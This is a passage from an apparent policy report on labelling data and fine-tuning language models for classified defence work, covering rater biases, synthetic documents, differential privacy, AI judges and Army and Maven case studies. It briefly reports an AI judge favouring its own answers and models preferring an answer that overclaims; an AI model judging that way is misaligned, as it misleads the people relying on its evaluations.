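In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were students at four institutions, including the US National War College and the NATO Defense College. Most were military officers, and the rest were civilians from organisations such as foreign ministries and intelligence agencies. Many people in such jobs hold clearances, so this is probably the large sample that most closely resembles a pool of cleared staff. Each survey asked participants to estimate the chances that each of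 30 to 40 statements was true, such as the statement that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

Statements that officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. All 19 groups of students were overconfident, as were men and women, soldiers and civilians, and Americans and non-Americans. Friedman also gave one War College group's survey to 775 people recruited online, who were about as overconfident as the officials.

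The officials were also too ready to believe what they read. *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), an article from Friedman's university, Dartmouth, describes how he tested this. Half the participants in one group of surveys estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance of the reverse. Without bias, the two averages should add up to about 100 percent, but the officials tended to favour whichever statement they were shown. A rater who reads in a model's summary that a port refuels two submarines a week may also be inclined to believe it. An office could guard against this by asking some raters whether a summary is accurate and others whether it contains an error.

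Friedman presents these quick survey answers as a measure of intuition, not of finished analysis. He also cites a study of 1,514 real forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which were underconfident overall. Labelling falls somewhere between the two. A rater who labels ten pairs an hour has more time for each pair than Friedman's participants had for each statement, but much less than an analyst has for a formal assessment, and nobody will review most of her choices.

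Training also reduced the bias. After spending two minutes looking at data on how overconfident people usually are, officials became substantially less overconfident, and their accuracy improved. This is a strong argument for cleared raters, since an employer can train five analysts more easily than thousands of crowd workers. But Friedman notes that most national security bureaucracies do not systematically collect the data needed to find and correct such biases.

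### Experience and framing

In one older experiment, security professionals did worse than students. Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2014), in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, gave 30 problems to intelligence agents, college students and adults who had finished college. The 36 agents came from an unnamed federal agency, according to the Association for Psychological Science's press release, *Intelligence Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making*.

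The problems tested framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are worded differently. In the best-known example, a disease threatens 600 people. One version offers a choice between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. The other offers a choice between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody dies. The options are the same in both versions, but people tend to take the gamble more often when the outcomes are described as deaths. The agents showed a larger effect than the students and were more confident in their choices. The other adults came in between.

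Reyna and colleagues explain this with fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that as people gain experience, they rely more on the gist of a situation and less on its exact details. To test the explanation, they changed the procedure in a way that made the students look as biased as the agents.

Framing could affect labelling because two summaries can present the same facts differently. One might report that nine of twelve fuel deliveries arrived, and the other that three of twelve did not. If experienced analysts react more strongly to that difference, their labels will train the reward model to favour one framing over another. An office could check for this by including some pairs that differ only in framing.

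But the sample was small and came from a single agency, and the problems asked people what they would do, not whether a text was correct. Researchers also still disagree about what framing effects mean and what causes them. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, argues that they come from generally adaptive mental processes and do not simply show irrationality. On that view, an analyst who reads something into a source's choice of words may often be right to do so. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, repeated and extended earlier experiments whose results challenge the usual explanations for the effects.

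### Judging by a common standard

Cleared analysts have written standards for a good report, which crowd workers usually lack. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires American analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and consider alternatives, among other things. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence turned these standards into a detailed scoring guide for reports. An office that wanted consistent labels might well use the guide to score a model's summaries.

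In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested how consistently people can apply the guide. Fifteen raters each scored 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems over four working days. Before that, they spent two hours in training, scoring sample reports together until they agreed on how to read the criteria. The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the reports and not from the raters.

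A single rater's reliability was 0.366, which is poor by the usual convention. Averaging the scores of two raters raised it to 0.498, three to 0.608, six to 0.768 and all fifteen to 0.897. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, five raters would reach about 0.74, which is good, but the office would get that reliability only on items that all five analysts had scored. If it gave most items to one rater each, as section 2 suggested for training data, most of its labels would have only a single rater's reliability.

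Removing one criterion from the guide helped about as much as doubling the number of raters. The criterion, on the use of visual information, had produced very inconsistent scores. Without it, three raters reached 0.759, almost the same as six raters using the full guide. The raters also complained that a report could gain marks for having the right headings and lose them for attempting an explanation and getting it slightly wrong. Training a model on such scores would strongly reward it for producing the headings.

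The fifteen raters were humanities postgraduates in Melbourne with experience of marking essays, not intelligence analysts. Marcoci and colleagues saw no obvious reason why professionals new to the guide would do much better, because marking essays against a guide is similar work. They left open how senior assessors would perform on real reports. Experience might make these assessors more consistent, but real reports are harder to judge.

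The standards themselves have defenders. A companion paper, *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, reports two controlled experiments and concludes that the directive, properly applied, could make intelligence work more precise and accountable. In a review of the debate, National Intelligence University (2024) writes that supporters and many critics agree that the standards improve on what came before, and that they raise "the collective floor, if not the shared ceiling". Raising the minimum quality of work would help labelling, since a few careless raters in a pool of five can badly distort the labels.

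Shared training can also produce shared bias. *The Limits of Intuition*, a War on the Rocks commentary in favour of the standards, cites a 2018 Army War College report on Iraq. According to that report, analysts expected a familiar, hierarchical, Soviet-style enemy, which made it harder for the United States to recognise the insurgency that grew after 2003. The commentary recommends applying the standards more strictly, including the one on alternatives. That might have helped, but raters who shared the same picture of the enemy could have scored one another's reports very consistently and still missed the insurgency.

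### Relying on the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice even when it is reliable. Both matter in output review because reviewers often see a classifier's verdict before giving their own.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Most then received a recommendation, attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

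People with a moderate background in AI relied on its advice the most. Those with the least background had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after the AI's advice. The chance rose to 25 percent as background increased, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. But they counted every change of answer, including changes made on good advice, so these percentages measure reliance, not error. The participants were members of the public, though Horowitz and Kahn expected the result to apply to military staff because identifying aircraft is a low-level task that doesn't require special expertise.

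Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) later tested that expectation in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
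|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched when told the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when told the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The second and third rows are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. The cadets also considered how much the adviser had been tested, which the public hardly did.

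This is the best experimental evidence that military training protects against automation bias. But West Point selects its students as well as training them, and Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove training was the cause. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, when people had much more experience with AI. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap makes little difference because the task had not changed.

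They treat the third row as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was equally common in both groups. That conclusion looks weak because the number of rounds they counted is about what one would expect if they had included every easier round with AI advice. If so, the row includes rounds in which people answered correctly at first, heard the AI agree and had no reason to switch.

The experiment could detect only one kind of automation bias, in which a person acts on bad advice. It could not detect failures to act because the system gave no warning. Those failures may matter more for someone reviewing summaries, because a missing "probably" is easy to overlook, and a busy reviewer may not go back to the original report if the classifier has not flagged the summary.

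Access to the source document should help raters. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a study of how people use a model's answers, found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Links to sources made them rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. Cleared raters therefore have an advantage over outsiders that does not depend on their judgement, because they are allowed to open the report that a summary came from.

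### Experts and models in a wargame

Some questions that security experts face have no right answer. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 people with academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds into 48 teams and had them play out a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The teams advised the president on rules of engagement for a new AI-enabled weapon, and then on how to respond after it caused Chinese casualties by mistake. The researchers then had three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate teams of the same kind of people, with 80 games for each version of the set-up.

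Players could choose from 21 actions over the whole game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. The models also failed to reproduce differences between people, as their choices did not change significantly when they were told that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

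These models had learned from ordinary raters' feedback, and they chose differently from the experts. This suggests that labels from an office's own experts might add something a commercial model lacks. The experiment cannot show whether the experts' choices were better, because Lamparth and colleagues designed the game to have no best action. They also acknowledge that their sample leaned towards an American point of view, and a cleared American pool would lean further. The models are now several generations old, and current ones may not differ from experts in the same way.

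### The comparison nobody has made

Researchers would learn more from the comparison of cleared and uncleared raters in section 2 if they also trained a copy of the same model on each pool's labels. They could use declassified intelligence reports as source material and plant factual errors in some summaries, so that part of the task had a known answer.

The experiment would need a third group, made up of uncleared specialists such as retired merchant officers or port managers. A cleared naval analyst differs from a crowd worker in both expertise and clearance, so if only those two groups were compared and the analyst's labels were better, nobody could tell which difference was responsible. If the specialists did as well as the analysts, the case for cleared raters would rest on their access to the documents, not on any special skill.

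None of these experiments varied whether participants had to answer for their judgements, so the effect of accountability is also untested. Supporters of cleared raters can reasonably argue that people whose names are on their work, and whose careers depend on it, will take more care than anonymous workers paid by the task. But accountability could also make labels worse, because an analyst who knows that her supervisor will see her choices may prefer the summary that agrees with the supervisor's last report. An agency could test this by having some raters label under their own names and others anonymously, though in an office of five the supervisor could probably guess who had labelled what.

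## Experiments on replacing classified data and cleared raters

An agency with too few cleared raters can try to use less of their time. Uncleared people could write imitation classified documents or work with declassified and open documents on the same subjects. Developers could train a model on unclassified tasks and hope that its good behavior carries over to classified ones. The agency could also keep the real documents and have a model label them under rules that cleared experts write. No published test compares any of these approaches with preference labels from cleared staff, so the best evidence comes from medicine, law, finance and old diplomatic cables.

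### Invented documents

*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a system for classifying legal communications. Its developers start with a structured specification, a program works out the labels from it, and the text is written last, so nobody has to label it afterwards. For an imitation report from the submarine office, the specification might record that the port supplied 400 tonnes of fuel in March and that the source was only fairly sure. A summary that gives the 400 tonnes as certain would contradict the specification, and no rater would have to judge it. The developers also use separate stocks of phrases and fictitious organisations for training and testing, so memorising wording doesn't help a model in the test.

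Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, tested a model trained largely on invented text. GPT-4 generated about 59 percent of the 78,358 training examples. The model sorts documents into seven categories, including medical, financial and confidential. It runs on one well-equipped personal computer, so an agency could use it on an air-gapped network.

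The model correctly labelled 95.0 percent of 1,000 invented documents and 93.8 percent of 500 documents from outside collections. The second figure combines very different results for two groups of documents. Four hundred apparently came from collections that also supplied training examples, and the other hundred were medical transcriptions from a collection that Dobrovolskyi deliberately kept out of training.

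| Model | Invented documents | Outside, familiar collections | Outside, unfamiliar collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 95.0% | 96.8% | 82% |
| Same model before fine-tuning | 86.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.9% | 83.0% | 100% |

On the unfamiliar collection, fine-tuning made the model worse. It filed 18 transcriptions under personal information, a mistake that the original model never made.

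The "confidential" category, which covers military orders and intelligence, matters most here. The fine-tuned model classified all 100 invented confidential examples correctly, but the outside set had no confidential examples because, as Dobrovolskyi notes, classified content is by definition unpublished. The same person produced the invented training documents and the invented test, so the perfect score may only mean that the model had learned that person's idea of a secret document.

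The labels on the test documents were not fully reliable either. Two people relabelled 200 of the documents without seeing the original labels, and reviewers then attributed 15 of the model's 25 apparent mistakes to labelling errors. The paper reports an accuracy of 90.8 percent after this review, but the 10 remaining errors in the 195 documents it kept would give about 95 percent.

Invented text can also have faults that a classification test misses. *SynthTextEval* (2025), a toolkit for evaluating synthetic text, notes that a classifier can score well even if the documents it learned from are incoherent or illogical. A rater judging whether a summary follows from a nine-page report needs a report that makes sense. One compromise is to put invented details into real text, as OpenAI (2026) did for part of the training data for Privacy Filter, its small model for finding personal information.

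### What the author of a substitute knows

An uncleared author can copy the look of an intelligence report from declassified examples, but she cannot compare her imitation with current reports. Suppose that half of the real reports on submarine fuelling now rely on a new sensor that tends to count the same ship twice. Her imitations would not include the sensor's data or its double counting, so a model trained on them would get no practice in noticing the error. Her tests would not reveal the gap, because she would also write them without knowing about the sensor.

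A cleared colleague could review her work, but his comments might reveal classified information. If she submits twenty imitation reports and he rejects every one in which the fuelling happens at night, she learns something about the real schedule. He could instead accept or reject the whole batch, which would tell her less but also help her less.

Because a cleared author knows about the sensor, her imitation may itself be classified under the derivative rules that cover summaries. Changing the name of the port doesn't help if the invented report still shows how the real sensor fails. The details that make an imitation good training material are often the ones that need protection. Some imitations will pass a classification review, especially where the danger lies in general knowledge rather than a particular source. Section 6 describes a nuclear classifier whose developers used synthetic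 prompts.

### Differential privacy

A model could also write the imitations. The agency would fine-tune it on real reports inside the secure network and take only the invented reports out. The risk is that the model will repeat what it read, and differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much it can reveal about any one document. A training procedure M meets the standard if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one document, and any set S of possible results:

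P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

Adding or removing one report can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Versions for language models usually allow a small extra probability of exceeding this limit. Developers achieve the guarantee by capping how far each document can move the weights in a training step and then adding random noise. The guarantee also covers everything the model later generates, provided it has no further access to the real reports.

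Suppose a rational outsider thinks it 50 percent likely that a particular report was in the training data. With ε = 1, the model's outputs can make the outsider at most 73 percent sure. With ε = 8, the limit is 99.97 percent, which guarantees almost no protection, although actual attacks often achieve much less than the limit allows.

The guarantee covers individual documents, but a secret is usually a fact that several documents share. If ten reports give the same fuelling schedule, the factor for all ten together is e^(10ε), or about 22,000 at ε = 1, and the model could learn the schedule and state it without breaking the guarantee. In a compartment about one port, most important facts will be in many reports. A small collection also needs more noise relative to what the model can learn from it, so the imitations would be worse. Classification rules don't set an acceptable ε, so somebody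 with a clearance would still have to read the imitations before they left the network.

### Declassified and open material

Declassified documents have the advantage that real officials wrote them about real events. An agency could remove the old classification markings, have a model write pairs of summaries, and send them to uncleared raters, including retired naval officers and other specialists.

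But most of these declassified documents are old. According to the State Department's *State AI Pilot Results June 24 2024* (2024), secret records that the government keeps permanently for their historical value lose their classification automatically once they are 25 years old, except where reviewers find grounds for an exemption. The declassified documents are also a selected sample, since reviewers hold back whatever is still sensitive. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (2016) used a database of about 1.76 million declassified State Department cables from the 1970s. Half had been unclassified from the start, and only about 5 percent had been Secret.

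Old documents can also contain classification markings that new ones lack. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, studied diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks had published. A simple classifier based on word counts separated sensitive cables from the rest with 99.0 percent accuracy. After the researchers removed leftover markings, such as the "(S)" at the start of a Secret paragraph, accuracy on a cleaned sample of 16,000 cables was 86.3 percent. The best model they tested, BERT, reached 89.1 percent and still missed about 13 percent of the sensitive cables. The cleaned sample was not the same set of cables as the original, so the markings may not explain the whole drop. Still, a classifier that relies on "(S)" would not work on a new summary that nobody has marked. An American agency could not simply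 adopt this collection, because leaking a document does not declassify it.

Open material on the same subject, such as shipping notices and commercial satellite photographs, is current. It is suitable for practice in summarising and checking figures, but not in weighing a secret source against a public one, which is a large part of an intelligence analyst's job.

### Training on unclassified tasks

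The simplest substitute is to train a model on unclassified tasks and use it on classified ones. Every commercial model on a classified network already depends on this to some extent, and the US Army has gone further by fine-tuning on its own unclassified text.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well learned preferences carry over between public datasets with the same general aim, such as helpfulness. A reward model trained on HelpSteer3 agreed with the original labels on 79.3 percent of new pairs from that dataset, but on only 61.0 percent of pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Part of the drop arose because Anthropic's labels are harder to predict, since even a model trained on them reached only 72.6 percent. Training on HelpSteer3 instead of Anthropic's data lowered agreement with Anthropic's labels by 11.7 points. The average reduction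 over all the combinations was 5.2 points.

Le and colleagues also replaced the original labels with labels from a much smaller model, which lowered performance by only another 1.2 points on average with the simplest training method. In these tests, the training material's similarity to the final task mattered more than whether the labels were the original ones. This favours AI feedback on real secret reports over human feedback on unclassified ones. But the small model had first learned from between 3,931 and 57,698 original labels, depending on the dataset, and the submarine office would need most of a year to collect even the smaller number. They also caution that their datasets differed in length, style and labelling rules together, so they could not tell which difference lowered performance.

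Preferences about style may carry over especially badly. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on sets of four answers in different styles, with a prompt that made only one of them suitable. The best model picked the right answer 49 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. If an office wants hedged, source-conscious prose, a commercial reward model may therefore still give higher scores to the style its original raters preferred.

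### AI feedback under experts' rules

AI feedback can use the real documents because the labelling model can run on the classified network. Cleared experts write rules, such as "The summary keeps every expression of uncertainty in the report". The model reads a report and two summaries of it, checks the summaries against each rule, and picks the better one.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the source of the rules matters. It collected 1,147 pairs of answers on which judges tend to go wrong, often because the worse answer is longer, tidier or more confident. Without seeing the answers, people wrote yes-or-no questions for each request, usually four to six. The table shows how often several AI judges agreed with the human preference.

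| AI judge | No rules | Its own rules | Rules written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Generating more rules by machine did not close the gap. The best automatic method recovered only 54 percent of the rules that people had written, and the missing rules could change which answer was preferred. One user asked for code that would convert any database query from one language to another, which is not realistic. The human-written rules favoured the answer that admitted this, while the model's rules favoured one that claimed to handle every case. An analyst who asks for a summary proving something the report does not prove would run into the same problem.

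A model given good rules can apply them about as consistently as an expert. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals in law and finance wrote 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks. On a sample of 101 tasks, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts on whether answers met the criteria with an average kappa of 0.605, compared with 0.589 between two experts.

But in both studies people wrote the rules for one request at a time, with 10 to 30 criteria per task in *PRBench*. An analyst who had to write five rules for every report would probably spend longer on that than on choosing the better summary. The office saves time only if the same rules work for many reports, and the evidence that they can is weaker. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, gave models the general guidelines for five datasets that experts in finance,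 law and biomedicine had labelled. The best of the ordinary models averaged 68.9 percent accuracy, ranging from 46.5 percent on one legal dataset to 83.5 percent on another. Models designed to reason at length were only slightly better. These models are all old now, and current ones would probably score higher. When three models discussed their answers, their accuracy improved somewhat and they ended in almost complete agreement, so agreement was a poor guide to whether they were right.

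As a compromise, experts could write rules or reference answers for a few dozen reports and let a model adapt them to the rest. Two studies on medical questions offer some support for this. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that rules written by models lacked the clinical detail of human ones, but came closer when the model first saw human rules for similar questions. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that rules written using a reference answer produced better models than rules written without one.

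### AI judges beside human experts

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers from four AI systems to questions that doctors had asked at work. Three of the systems then judged the same pairs without expert rules. They generally agreed with the physicians about the best system but not about the order of the others. On a scale from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.467, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.267 and GPT-5.5 averaged −0.200, largely because it favoured its own answers. The three together scored −0.067. With only four systems to rank, a single swap changes these scores a lot, and the physicians agreed only modestly with one another, with a kappa no higher than 0.38.

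Adding more AI judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 83 cases in which one AI judge had been confidently wrong, and in every case the median verdict of three other models was the same wrong answer. Because of this shared bias, an agency with three vendors' models on its network should not count them as three independent raters.

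Other medical evidence is more favourable. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies and found that AI judges agreed with experts between 66 and 96 percent of the time, with a median of 83 percent. But agreement depends heavily on how it is defined. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83 percent of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51 percent. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that on complex tasks such as diagnosis, models agreed with physicians almost as often as physicians agreed with each other. On such tasks, an AI judge may be able to replace one expert about as well as a second expert could.

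Models are worse at standing in for a particular person. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a model given some of a buyer's choices between product descriptions predicted the rest correctly 61.6 percent of the time. An office that wants labels like those its own five analysts would give should not expect a model to learn their preferences from a few examples.

### Checking instead of labelling

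The main argument for substitutes is that checking takes less of the experts' time than labelling. The State Department has tried this approach on real classified records. According to the American Historical Association, the department trained a classifier on human reviews of cables from 1995 and 1996 to sort later cables into those to release, those to protect and those a person should read. GovExec (2023) reported that the classifier's decisions matched those of human reviewers on about 96 percent of more than 78,000 cables from 1997, and that it reduced their workload by up to 63 percent. The classifier is still in use, and an official said on a panel that such tools were faster and more consistent than a human team, according to a sponsored page on Federal News Network (2026).

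Reviewers also checked samples of the machine's decisions on the 1998 cables. They agreed with it on 99.9 percent of 1,587 cables that it would have released, according to figures published by the National Academies. For cables that it would have kept secret, which made up about 1 percent of the total, agreement was 86.9 percent in one check and 58.1 percent in a second check of 405 cables. The department had expected 85 percent in the second check and concluded that the reviewers had misread the guidance. A spot check therefore measures agreement with reviewers, who can be wrong. If a machine and an expert each err independently on 5 percent of yes-or-no items, they will disagree on 9.5 percent.

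Suppose that a model labels 10,000 pairs of summaries for the submarine office, and the analysts check 200 chosen at random. At ten pairs an hour this takes 20 hours of work, against 1,000 hours to label everything. They find ten errors, which is 5 percent. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) gives the usual formula for the margin of error:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/200) = 0.030

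The true error rate is then probably between 2 and 8 percent. The Wilson interval, which works better for small counts, gives 2.7 to 9.0 percent, or roughly 270 to 900 wrong labels, of which the analysts have found ten. They would have to check 800 pairs to halve the margin.

It also matters for training whether the errors lean the same way, such as towards confident summaries, but ten errors are too few to tell. Even if eight of them did, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 11 percent of the time.

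Rare categories are harder still. The next table assumes that the machine made no mistakes on the items the analysts checked in each category. The last column gives the highest error rate consistent with that result at 95 percent confidence.

| Items in the category, out of 10,000 | Expected number among the 200 | Chance of checking none | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | almost zero | 14% |
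| 100 | 2 | 13% | 78% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 82% | unknown |

Summaries that could expose a human source might be one such category. If there are 100 of them and the machine gets every one wrong, its overall error rate rises by at most one percentage point, well within the margin of error.

The analysts could check every item that the machine puts in the rare category, but they would not find the ones it missed. If it correctly flags 60 of the 100 rare items, and they spend their other 140 checks on the remaining 9,940 items, they have a 57 percent chance of finding none of the 40 it missed. It is better to search for likely misses, for instance by checking every summary of a report that cites a human source. To limit automation bias, the analysts should also label each item before they see the machine's label.

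*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes another way to get more use from experts' labels. It uses a model's internal activations to extend a small number of preference labels to many more pairs. In a small test with human judges, models trained on the extended labels did better than models trained on 50,000 original labels when one training method was used, but worse when another was used.

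For testing a model, a large set of machine labels may be less useful than a small set of human ones. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models' labels led to the wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time. Wording the instructions carefully made almost no difference, and tasks on which people agreed closely were no less prone to these errors. With 100 human labels alone, about 10 percent of tests found an effect that did not exist. Combining human and machine labels without correction raised that to 30 to 40 percent. Statistical corrections reduced the false findings, but the share of real effects that the tests missed rose by up to 60 percentage points.

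If the office wants to know whether its new model is better than the old one, its analysts would therefore do well to spend their 20 hours comparing 200 pairs of the models' summaries themselves. The margin of error would be about 7 points, small enough to confirm that the new model is better if it wins 61 percent of the comparisons, but not if it wins 54 percent.

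## Case reports of labelling and fine-tuning on secure networks

Most of what is public about fine-tuning for secure networks comes from the organisations that did it, including an Army research centre and a company that sells military models. Journalists have added some details of the Pentagon's plans, and a freedom-of-information lawsuit has produced contract documents. These accounts cover the data and machines in much more detail than the people who judged the results.

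### Fine-tuning behind an air gap

If the submarine office wants to fine-tune its own copy of a model, the developer supplies the weights as files. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, though the largest commercial models are many times bigger. Security staff scan the files, confirm that nobody has altered them and copy them onto the secure network. The training software and every program it depends on come in the same way.

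Inside the secure network, someone selects the reports, removes text that is useless for training, such as distribution lists, and sets some reports aside for testing. The five qualified analysts write example answers or label pairs of summaries. Engineers train the model on local machines, and cleared users try it on the test reports. If they like the result, the office's security and technical officials approve the model for use. Labels, weights and test results stay on the network. The developer may hear only that the model did well or badly.

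A few small companies specialise in making commercial models usable on secret data. The founder of one, Ask Sage, told Fortune (2026) that this was "probably a $2 billion market", though that estimate comes from a seller.

Training can take much less time than labelling data or getting staff cleared. The Army's TRACLM, described below, took 26 hours to train on one workstation with four graphics processors. The office's analysts would need about five months to label 2,000 pairs, and a new engineer could easily wait that long for a Top Secret clearance.

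The air gap causes the most difficulty when mistakes need correcting. If users of an ordinary commercial model notice that it keeps dropping "probably" from summaries, they can send the developer the prompt and output so its engineers can reproduce the fault. In the submarine office, both are Secret. Someone has to write an unclassified report that triggers the same fault, which may not work if the fault depends on how real reports are worded, or a cleared engineer has to come and look. OpenAI says that under its agreement with the Pentagon it will have cleared engineers helping the government, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop".

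The developer usually delivers a fix as a new set of weights. The office can't simply add the changes it made to the old weights to the new ones, so it has to train and test again. If that takes three months and the developer replaces the model every two, the office will always be behind. It may reasonably decide that the newest commercial model without local training is better than last year's model with it.

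The office could also lose its vendor. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work from Anthropic's models to other companies' models after a dispute over contract safeguards. Any office that had fine-tuned a copy of Claude would have had to fine-tune a replacement. It could still train the new model on its example answers, but its preference labels would be less useful because they compare pairs of answers that Claude wrote, and another model may make different mistakes.

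Emil Michael, the under secretary who gave the 90 percent figure, also told reporters that military users of one targeting and intelligence system liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Preference judgements by people who use the models on classified work are rarely made public. But Michael gave no number of users or tasks, and his department was fighting Anthropic in court.

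### Labelling imagery

That system, Maven, grew out of Project Maven, the best-known military labelling programme. The project began in 2017 to develop software that could find vehicles, buildings and people in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Its founding memorandum, by Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work, listed data labelling among the team's first tasks. An annotator draws a box around an object and names it, and the software learns from many such boxes.

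People without clearances did some of the early labelling for Project Maven. The Intercept reported in 2019 that Google, while a contractor on the project, had used online crowd workers who did not know whom the work was for to label satellite images. Google could do this because its part of the project used unclassified images.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, later took over much of Maven. In 2024 it announced a labelling contract worth up to $708 million, which it then awarded to Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company. The company recruits veterans and neurodivergent people, and says this workforce is one reason its labels are good. That is a commercial claim, and readers cannot infer the labels' error rate from the size of the contract or the staff's clearances. At an invented rate of $100 an hour, the full sum would buy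 about seven million hours of labelling, while the submarine office's five analysts can spare about 500 hours a year.

Imagery is well suited to labelling by cleared staff. Most people can learn to tell a tank from a truck, so an agency can hire and train many annotators, and a second annotator can check a bounding box without reading anything else. It is harder to check whether a summary misrepresents its source.

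Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, while the finished Maven system was right about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. The drop in snow looks more like the result of too few labelled snow scenes than of careless labelling, but the accuracy figures alone aren't enough to tell which. To find out, the agency would need to have a second team relabel a sample without seeing the first team's labels.

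### TRACLM

*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) is the fullest account of a military organisation fine-tuning its own language model. Ruiz and Sell worked at The Research and Analysis Center, part of Army Futures Command. The models they describe are now very old, but the problem that led to them came up on a classified network.

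In October 2022 the centre was supporting Project Convergence, a large Army experiment that tests whether new technologies work together. Analysts collected each day's notes and reports and used T0, an open model with three billion weights, to summarise them, sort them by topic and judge their tone. T0, which had learned mostly from ordinary internet text, did well in many cases but did worse on text full of Army jargon or technical descriptions of equipment. Replacing it with a commercial model was not feasible because the work was classified and ChatGPT did not yet exist.

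Ruiz and Sell decided to adapt open models to Army language using unclassified documents. They downloaded more than 4,300 Army publications, about 82 million tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). Regulations made up a fifth of the text, and most of the rest was technical publications, training material and manuals. Training a model of this size from scratch takes trillions of tokens, so their approach depended on a fairly small amount of Army text being enough to adapt a model already trained on English.

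They made three versions. For the first, they trained a three-billion-parameter model on the raw text with almost no cleaning. It could continue a passage but not follow instructions. For the second, they used a larger model, removed tables of contents and reference lists from the text, and added about 52,000 general question-and-answer pairs. This model could answer a question but struggled with follow-up questions. For the third, they used another model, Mixtral, to turn the Army documents into about 500,000 questions and answers. Mixtral also graded its own output, and had up to ten attempts to write an acceptable question of each type for each passage. They then trained a third base model on these pairs and about 300,000 general ones.

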